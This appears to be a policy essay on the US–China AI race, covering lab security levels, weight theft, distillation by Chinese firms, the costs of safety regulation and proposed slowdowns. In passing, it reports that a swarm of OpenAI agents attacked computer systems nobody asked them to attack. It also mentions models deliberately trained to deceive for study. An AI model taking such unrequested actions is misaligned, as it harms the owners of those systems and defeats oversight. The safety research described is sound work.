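| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as a second check at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, testing by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access, a programme to detect insiders, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
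| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network, eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts it consulted largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state agency.

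A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so a laboratory can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the building. If the hardware let out only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days, nearly three years, to remove a one-terabyte file. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful, but others thought they would do little to stop a thief and a lot of harm to legitimate work.

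No such limit protects a secret that an engineer can explain in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's security levels to training methods and design know-how. Better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival who stole two years of progress at that rate could do the same work with an eighth of the compute. A stolen method is also useful for many future models, but only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The paper's main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, in which each employee learns only what the job requires. This becomes very restrictive at the higher levels, because the secret is in people's heads and conversations as well as in files.

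### Where the laboratories stood in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 assessment, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. At that level they could probably stop criminals and dishonest employees but not a determined state. Anthropic's published 2025 standard was consistent with this, since it excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company from the threats it covered.

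Even SL3 may be too high. The assessment cites a hacker's reported entry into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and three lapses at Anthropic within two months of 2026. In March, a misconfigured system revealed information about the Mythos model before the company planned to announce it, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, a group of outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day of its limited release. The assessment does not attribute any of this to China, and using a model is much less serious than copying its weights. But Anthropic's leaders warn about the dangers of AI as often as anyone in the industry, so these lapses are the best recent evidence for the charge.

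It is also hard to hold companies to their promises. They publish their security plans in safety frameworks, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

### Theft by insiders and hackers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google he founded an AI company in China. Prosecutors said he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. US authorities arrested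 him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage part of the verdict because he found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The conviction for stealing trade secrets stands, and Ding is appealing. In October the State Department nevertheless sanctioned Ding's company, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus.

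Aschenbrenner and Arnold both cited this case, before the trial, as an example of Chinese espionage. Since the ruling, it is stronger evidence that an ambitious employee could steal from Google for a year than that Beijing sent him. It still reflects badly on the laboratories, because Ding was the kind of insider that SL3 is supposed to stop. Aschenbrenner adds that Google caught Ding only because he drew attention to himself, for instance by starting a prominent company, so more careful thieves may have escaped.

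Other cases connect the Chinese state more firmly to hacking, but not to the loss of a model. Harris and Harris mention state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft key to sensitive cloud data, and a Chinese group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model's weights leaked irreversibly. The models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, ended up on the open internet. There is no public case of China stealing a frontier model's weights, although a state that had done so would want to keep it secret.

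### Distillation by customers

A rival can distil a model without a break-in by buying access to it and training on a very large number of its answers, but the rival gets neither the weights nor the training methods. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the dispute is about distilling someone else's model against the seller's terms.

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, the brand of Zhipu, whose leaders had signed IDAIS statements. The advisory says that the campaigns form the core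 of the companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was likely aware of them, which is a weaker accusation than saying it directed them.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and would benefit from restrictions on them. The agencies' agreement adds weight, but it is unclear how much of their evidence came from the American companies. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic has since attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but neither its figures nor the agencies' show how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that Beijing has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

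These distillation campaigns provide little evidence about whether anyone neglected the security of the weights. A laboratory could reach SL5 and still have its models' capabilities copied this way, because it has to send out answers to make money. To prevent distillation, a company has to know who its customers are and notice suspicious use, which is a different job from guarding a data centre. Safety advocates have a reason to care about distillation, since Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping someone develop a biological weapon.

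### Neglect by laboratories and neglect by advocates

People worried about catastrophic AI helped to write much of the literature that critics now use against them. RAND's 2024 study came from a centre that works on biological threats and dangerous new technologies. The researchers thanked Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, both known for their work on alignment, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. The study attributes its funding only to "gifts from RAND supporters", so it is better evidence of who took part than of who paid. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the study's lead researcher, Nevo, later proposed a national effort to reach the highest security level. A first draft of a technical standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

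Safety advocates also developed the frameworks in which companies make their security promises. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had published such frameworks. They set out the protections a model needs, including security, based on its abilities, although RAND complained in 2024 that they did not yet contain concrete security plans.

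Laboratory security is a familiar subject within the movement. FAR.AI, a safety research group, hosted a talk called *Security* whose speaker assumed most of the audience had already read the RAND study. The project behind *AI 2027* published a separate security forecast. In August 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, noted that four companies now said their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. The companies' assurances therefore depended on keeping the weights out of extremists' hands, and the post questioned whether their security was good enough.

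The harshest critics share the safety advocates' fears about AI. Harris and Harris want a government project to study how to keep control of superintelligence, and warn that this may be impossible. Aschenbrenner also devotes a chapter to aligning superintelligence. He wants a lead over China partly because it would leave time for safety work, and he calls security the first defence against an AI system that escapes control. This suggests that the charge is mostly an argument among people who fear AGI about what to do first.

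California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the clearest test of what advocates asked for in law. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers must follow their framework but may withhold details whose publication would endanger security. The law requires no particular level of protection, so a company with modest security could comply by describing it honestly. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) counts Anthropic's support for the law in the company's favour.

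Arnold's objection to transparency applies to this clause too, since publishing a description doesn't keep intruders out. But the year before, safety groups had sponsored a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required reasonable protection against theft of the most powerful models, including by sophisticated attackers. Andreessen's firm lobbied against it, and Newsom vetoed it.

The charge is partly right. The first safety framework and RAND's interim study both appeared in 2023, after Ding had taken his files and years after OpenAI and DeepMind were founded. The safety movement also comes from a scientific culture that values publication. Christiano and Amodei were among those who published reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use that method as their example of a discovery that would have given a rival a lasting advantage if the rival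 had stolen it before publication.

The companies are more to blame, because they decide what to spend and whom to trust. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security, though the company's stated reason was that he had leaked information. Another former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably expected only a light punishment for bad security, and feared losing the race if they improved it. He said this was a guess, but it matches Aschenbrenner's explanation that a company takes the whole loss from slowing down while the country gets most of the benefit. Outside advocates can't change that by writing about security more often, and would probably do better to ask for a rule that binds every competitor.

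Anthropic is the hardest case to classify because its founders left OpenAI over safety concerns. Its leaders could have spent more on security without having to persuade anyone else.

### What strict security would cost safety research

Aschenbrenner thinks strict security is worth the delay. If it makes American laboratories 10% slower, he argues, the country still keeps 90% of its progress as an advantage, but it keeps none if China steals everything. This assumes that China would steal everything without strict security and nothing with it.

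A more cautious version compares the delay with the lead. Working at 90% speed for two years loses about 2.4 months of progress. If the American lead is twelve months and a theft would wipe it out, strict security preserves more of the lead than it loses only if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. With a six-month lead, the cut has to be more than 40 points. If security slows research by 30%, even a twelve-month lead requires a cut of more than 60 points. RAND's experts disagreed most about the costly measures at SL4 and SL5, including how much they would help, so nobody knows which of these cases is closest. Measures that stop criminals but not Chinese intelligence would do little for the lead, although they would keep a dangerous model away from terrorists.

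Strict security rules would probably hurt safety research more than the average project. Much of that research involves experiments on the most capable model available, such as trying to make it deceive its testers or looking inside it to see how it reached an answer. Researchers therefore need broad access to the model and often to its weights. Some of RAND's experts would cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most. The rules would also make it harder for outside testers to check a company's claims.

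Protecting algorithmic secrets would restrict researchers' daily lives further. The highest security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe include isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and communication. These measures would end most scientists' participation in dialogues with China. One senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading laboratories were born abroad, many of them in China. The brothers say that Chinese intelligence pressures people through their relatives in China, and they want a new system for vetting foreign talent. It would fall hardest on Chinese and Chinese American researchers, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and could drive away people safety teams need.

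*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies first secure the models they use only internally. Some of these have no safeguards, and researchers have trained others to deceive or misbehave in order to study those behaviors. They are among the most dangerous models to lose, and safety teams work with them every day.

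## Whether safety regulation helps China catch up

Strict security slows a laboratory down in order to protect its lead over China. Most other safety rules slow it down for different reasons, such as giving testers time to find out whether a model is dangerous. Critics say these delays help China, because most of the rules don't apply to Chinese companies. This accusation doesn't depend on anyone talking to China, and it has probably shaped American law more than all the other accusations.

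### From Andreessen's essay to the slowdown debate

Marc Andreessen gave the argument that safety regulation helps China its best-known form in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. He argued that AI was a machine, no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers', Warns the Bigger Danger is China* reports that he saw Chinese dominance of AI as the greater threat. He wanted companies of every size to build AI aggressively without government barriers, and Western AI to dominate the world, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* He also warned that big companies could use false claims about risk to get rules that protected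 them from competitors.

Whether the risk of helping China outweighs the case for safety regulation depends partly on whether AI itself could cause a catastrophe. If it can't, any delay is a loss. Someone who thinks it can, and who also fears China, needs to know how long a rule would delay the United States and how much time the country has to spare.

The argument that safety regulation helps China catch up resurfaced in 2024, when California considered SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Opponents said it would discourage American companies from releasing open-weight models, whose later use they can't control, and that Chinese models would take their place. OpenAI wrote that American competitiveness and national security called for federal rather than state rules. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he argued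 instead that a law based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, partly because they argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. In December, Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. According to the order, American companies could win the race with adversaries only if they were free of cumbersome regulation.

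In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for an AI slowdown, and Trump answered that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and called a slowdown self-sabotage.

The argument that safety regulation helps China catch up has changed much less than the rules it is used against. California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, requires a few large developers to publish their safety plans. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 put duties on schools, hospitals and employers that use AI to make decisions about people. Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from using a new model for certain purposes for two or three months. Of these measures, only the pause would directly delay developers. Disclosure requires money and staff time, and rules on users may discourage customers.

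### Alexander's estimate for disclosure rules

The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, tried to work out how much a disclosure rule costs. He is on the side of the safety advocates and helped to write *AI 2027*. His estimate covers SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. These would make the biggest companies publish a safety plan and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. He reasons as follows:

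1. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China.
2. A tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, or between half a generation and a full generation of models (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation).
3. The required tests would cost a large company perhaps $25 million. Two non-profits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets that Alexander puts at $5 million and $15 million a year.
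4. Training GPT-6 would probably cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add a thousandth or less.
5. People at the laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs for everything. He adds another 1% for what advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.
6. With costs 2% higher, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as big.

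Alexander doesn't convert the cost increase into days, but his second step makes that possible. If every tenfold increase in compute saves the same amount of time, the delay is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of new cost to old cost, multiplied by one to two years. For a 2% increase, the logarithm of 1.02 is about 0.0086, which gives a delay of three to six days.

| Change | Advantage left, starting from 10 times | Time lost if tenfold is worth one year | Time lost if tenfold is worth two years |
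|---|---|---|---|
| Training costs rise 1% | 9.9 times | 1.6 days | 3 days |
| Training costs rise 2% | 9.8 times | 3 days | 6 days |
| Training costs rise 10% | 9.1 times | 15 days | 30 days |
| Training costs double | 5 times | 110 days | 220 days |
| China buys enough chips to cut the advantage to 2 times | 2 times | 255 days | 510 days |

The last row comes from Alexander's comparison with chip exports. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without chip smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Direct sales to China of an advanced Nvidia chip then under discussion would cut the advantage to about twofold. By this measure, such sales would do about 80 times as much damage as a 2% rise in training costs. Washington has since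 allowed sales of a different chip, the H200, so the tenfold estimate may already be out of date.

Alexander uses the comparison to question the critics' motives, because some of the loudest, including David Sacks, support chip sales to China. This is a fair complaint against them, but it doesn't apply to hawks who want strict chip controls and no safety rules.

Alexander also thinks safety rules might increase the American lead, partly because SB 53 has a clause on protecting model weights. Chips that report their location would help more. If they ended smuggling, and the Institute for Progress is right about how much smuggling there is, they would add six to twelve months to the lead on his scale, more than fifty times what he thinks the rules would subtract. He adds that a small rule now could prevent a panicked one after a disaster, like the aviation rules that followed the attacks of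 11 September 2001.

### Krishnan's reply

Rohit Krishnan, replying in Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of Alexander's points but thinks he measured the wrong thing. The estimate treats safety work as a separate task that a company can pay for and otherwise ignore. Krishnan argues that every new approval slows the rest of the organisation, and that speed matters a great deal if AI is about to improve itself. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department. He thinks they slow the company by far more than that. He adds that the brilliant 22-year-olds the laboratories want to hire may not want to work somewhere with more compliance.

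A model from another debate allows a rough estimate of these effects. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) treats the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a company with 2% less compute would progress about 0.9% more slowly, losing about three days a year, which is close to the figure from Alexander's scale. If compliance made its researchers 10% less productive, progress would be 5.6% slower, a loss of about 20 days a year. The exponents are only estimates, but the results support Krishnan's view that friction could easily slow a company more than testing would.

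Nobody has measured the friction, and a tenth of all research labour seems far too high an estimate for SB 53, because a small staff can write a safety plan without interrupting most engineers. The Facebook example is also hard to judge, because Krishnan gives no figure for how much the lawyers slow the company down. He admits they presumably prevent enough trouble to justify the delay.

Some evidence on hiring counts against Krishnan's view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that competitors often copied a practice once a few candidates had mentioned it. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, but a commenter on Krishnan's article had noticed the same thing among researchers who had never followed the AI safety movement. They generally wanted to build AGI with some care, and many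 had moved to Anthropic.

Krishnan also worries that regulation usually grows, as it did in finance after 2008. Alexander agrees that stricter rules could one day slow American AI substantially, but the two disagree about whether that is a reason to oppose mild rules now. Krishnan would judge each rule separately, and says most of those proposed so far don't seem to have turned the United States into "the Brussels of AI".

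He also thinks the answer depends on how one expects AI to develop. If the first country to build self-improving AI wins everything, and the race is close, losing a few weeks could be disastrous. If AI improves gradually and the United States keeps a tenfold compute advantage, rules on developers do almost no harm to its position.

### How long the lead was in December 2026

Alexander thought the United States was one to two years ahead. A year later, the gap between publicly available models was much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

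Other estimates are a little higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap between open and closed models at about four months in September. It measured the length of the tasks that models can complete, and found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though fitted trends like these often break. The companies may also have better unreleased models, as Raschka points out, so the American lead could be longer than public comparisons show.

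A shorter lead hardly strengthens the case against disclosure rules. If ten times as much compute gains a developer only three months, then 2% more compute gains it less than a day. Even at Alexander's higher estimate of three to six days, disclosure would be a one-time loss of 3% to 7% of a 93-day lead.

The friction Krishnan describes would be a bigger problem because it accumulates. If Chinese laboratories kept their present speed and American ones became 5% slower, the 93-day American lead would last about five years. At 10% slower it would last two and a half years, and at 25% about one year. Chinese companies must also follow rules, including registration with regulators and limits on content, so the effect on the lead depends on the difference between the two countries' regulatory burdens.

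Raschka's history of earlier releases is a weak test. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, before any American state regulated frontier developers. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, both released after SB 53 became law, were 95 and 64 days behind. But Chinese companies also gained access to better Nvidia chips in this period, and American agencies have accused them, including Moonshot, of large distillation campaigns. Either is a more likely cause of the narrowing than the law's requirement to publish a safety plan.

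Alexander's fourth step has held up less well than his conclusion. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, far below Alexander's $25 billion. Tests costing $25 million would add 18% to that. But a company also pays for the experiments that lead up to the final run, and the tests would again cost less than 1% of a research budget of several billion dollars a year.

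Kaplan's statement is a bigger problem for the second step, which attributes the American lead to chips. A method that saves compute helps whoever learns it, so once it spreads, Chinese developers can do a good deal with fewer chips. Compute still matters because researchers need it to find these methods, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource". In the formula Tadepalli uses, a laboratory with ten times the research compute and equal staff would progress 2.8 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with a three-month gap unless Chinese laboratories are learning a lot from American ones.

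It also affects the rules themselves. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. Most of Anthropic's recent models would fall below it, although the company still trains some larger ones. Newsom's worry about smaller models now looks well founded. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by an anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A Chinese laboratory could perhaps train a dangerous model in a data centre too small for inspectors to notice.

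The three-month figure is also weak evidence about military power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why model quality should count for more than factories, energy or engineers. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. Aschenbrenner would answer that even six months matter once AI can do AI research.

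### What a waiting period would delay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the slowdown he proposed in September: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

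Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought the United States could coordinate the pace of AI development with others without losing its lead. He wanted Washington to keep its chip restrictions and crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

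The second essay, on 30 November, made a more precise proposal for a law. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Under this wording, the company could still sell the new model immediately, use it for safety research, and keep developing the next model with the help of older ones.

A 90-day wait would last almost as long as the American lead, by Raschka's estimate. By the time an American company could use its new model for research, a Chinese laboratory would be about to finish an equally good one, which no American law would stop it from using immediately. A 60-day wait would leave the Americans a head start of about a month. These figures are rough because both sides can use models internally before releasing them.

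*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) models how far such waits would postpone two milestones. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. The figures below are medians with wide uncertainty, except in the second column, which subtracts each wait from 93 days.

| Wait | Head start left from 93 days | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
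|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's voluntary rule | 79 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposed law | 33 to 3 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the law assumes that it takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Even so, the critics have a strong case on this point. A two-month delay before AI research is fully automated would use up about two-thirds of a three-month lead, and the later delay is longer than the whole lead. If China kept its present pace and nothing else changed, a delay of this length in the US alone could let China catch up.

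If safety regulation slowed American AI companies, Chinese companies might slow down too. They have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, partly by learning from published American research and, if American agencies are right, from the answers of American models. Slower American progress would give them less to learn from. That would protect some of the American lead, though nobody knows how much.

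But under the proposal as worded, a Chinese laboratory with a fraudulent account could use a new American model for its own research on the day of release, while the company that built it was still waiting to do so. Closing this gap would require companies to delay the release as well, which would cost them far more money.

Tighter chip controls could offset the time lost to a slowdown. If Chris McGuire is right that they would extend the US lead over China to eighteen months or more, the United States could lose five months and still be ahead. Slowing down while relaxing the controls would shrink the lead in two ways, so it makes sense for Amodei to propose the slowdown and tighter controls together. Critics who quote only the slowdown leave out the controls, which hawks would like.

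People who want a much longer pause largely agree with the critics that the American lead is too short to allow one. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also called for the two governments to consider pacing AI development together. Amodei rejects a general pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

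So far the voluntary steps are too small to affect the race much. Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model to improve its successors for 14 days after training. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates from his model that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

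OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different kind of limit, based on "loss", a measure of a model's errors when it is first trained to predict text. Laboratories would agree on levels of loss that they would not pass until they could understand and monitor AI better. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in reply, but sees drawbacks in using loss alone because it doesn't reflect later training in skills such as programming. Such a limit could hurt an American lead more than a 90-day wait because it has no end date. A Chinese laboratory that had not agreed to it would reach the same level a few months later and continue past it.

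Embedded evaluators would cause little delay, but they would give more people an employee's access to training methods. Those methods are more valuable to spies the more algorithms matter, so Washington would have to vet the evaluators as strictly as the staff.

None of this was law by early December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

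### Rules on users and the spread of Chinese models

Alexander thinks the United States is more likely to lose its advantage in using AI than in building it. In his account, China expects its models to stay a year or two behind and hopes to make up for this by putting them into factories, drones and public services faster than America does. He therefore worries more about laws such as Colorado's than about SB 53. As passed in 2024, the Colorado act required institutions that use AI for important decisions to assess every year whether it might discriminate, to notify the people those decisions affect, and to let them appeal.

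A big developer can absorb the cost of a safety plan, but a small clinic that fears a lawsuit may decide not to use AI at all. Estimates of training budgets don't include this lost adoption, and ten times as much compute can't make up for it. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against rules on users than against disclosure by developers, although campaigners often call both AI safety. People whose main concern is catastrophe have little reason to defend a rule about hiring software. Its supporters defend it on grounds of fairness, which they would have to weigh against slower adoption.

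Leavy sees another danger in the 2026 slowdown plan. He thinks a country can win at AI either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks China already leads in the second. People downloaded Qwen, a family of Chinese models, three billion times in six months. Amodei's plan assumes that an owner can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but that is impossible once other people have downloaded it. A law based on that assumption could stop American companies from releasing open-weight models while Chinese ones stayed in use.

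That is a good reason to write such a law carefully, but China took the lead in open models when no American safety law forbade releasing weights. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly three months further behind than Kimi. The leading American companies keep their best models closed mainly because they make money by selling access to them.

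The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later could take years.

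Mozilla found that an open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on one index and cost 30% as much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. A company that downloads an open model's weights can also retrain the model on its own data and run it on its own machines, which the sellers of closed models don't allow.

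Disclosure rules have almost no influence on whether customers choose American or Chinese models, since adding 1% or 2% to the cost of training would barely change what customers pay. A Colorado hospital would have the same duties whether its software ran on Claude or Kimi. The House chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models to compete with them.

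## Claims of Chinese influence on American opposition to AI, and industry money on the other side

Safety rules have so far delayed American developers only a little, but local opposition to data centres may be delaying them more. By the end of August 2026, this opposition had stalled or stopped dozens of projects worth about $150 billion, according to *Trump: Keep opposing data centres and China will be overjoyed* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. The Republican governor of Texas had halted hundreds more.

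Some critics say that American opposition to AI helps China, and others that China is behind it. The first claim could be true even if every protester acted independently, but the second needs evidence of Chinese money, instructions or covert persuasion. Two Democratic senators made only the first claim when they attacked a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt new data centres. Mark Warner called the bill "idiocy" that would give China the edge, and John Fetterman called it "China First".

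People who say that protests against data centres help China have a reasonable case. When protests stop a data centre, American laboratories have less compute, unless the developer builds it somewhere else. Donald Trump, who also thinks the protests help China, wrote on 31 August that plenty of other places wanted the projects.

### The evidence that China steers the protests

The fullest case for the second claim is *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), which Sam Lyman wrote for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin. Lyman is a former adviser and chief speechwriter to Scott Bessent. He describes three channels of influence: state media, a network of American non-profits, and foreign charitable foundations.

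In March 2026 the state-run China Daily published an article on how the AI boom was raising American electricity bills. The state broadcaster CGTN had made a similar complaint in October. Lyman thinks Beijing reveals its motives by spreading such warnings while paying up to half the energy costs of its own data centres. According to Domino Theory, an earlier survey by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, found outlets linked to China, Russia and Iran emphasising energy prices, local protests and the use of old coal plants. Lyman drew on the same Chinese articles, so his report doesn't independently confirm the survey. The articles are evidence of what Beijing wants Americans to think, but they don't show that protesters in Ohio have read them.

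Samm Sacks of New America told Semafor that Chinese state media were probably exploiting existing American stories, not planting them. Consistent with her view, 71% of Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed data centres in their communities, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Vice President JD Vance attributed perhaps 99% of the backlash to rising energy prices.

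Lyman's evidence on the non-profits is stronger. Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai, sold his company and gave away most of his wealth, much of it to left-wing groups. In 2023 the New York Times called the groups he funds part of a "global web of Chinese propaganda". They include Tricontinental, a Marxist think tank that has attacked American chip restrictions since 2021, and CodePink, an anti-war group that his wife co-founded. In January 2026 CodePink published an article against data centres that named two Meta sites and presented the campaign as resistance to a "new Cold War on China".

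These groups share Beijing's position on chips and also campaign against data centres. But their money comes from Singham, and sharing Beijing's position does not show that they take its orders. Police in Delhi have alleged that the Chinese government is the network's "ultimate paymaster". Several US congressional committees have investigated, but when Lyman wrote in May, none of the groups had been charged under the Foreign Agents Registration Act.

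In June, Lyman's *Anatomy of a Psy-op* (2026) added 21 campaigns in 14 states by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small far-left party. Lyman says these campaigns stalled about $23.6 billion of investment. That is about a sixth of the $150 billion, though the two counts may not cover the same projects. The neighbours who joined the party's campaigns also may not have needed persuading.

The foreign foundations have little connection to Beijing. The largest belong to the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the British billionaire Alan Parker, and they mostly support environmental and progressive causes. Some of their grantees were among the more than 230 organisations that signed a December 2025 letter demanding a moratorium on data centres. Lyman connects Parker's foundation with China through grants meant to cut carbon emissions from the Belt and Road.

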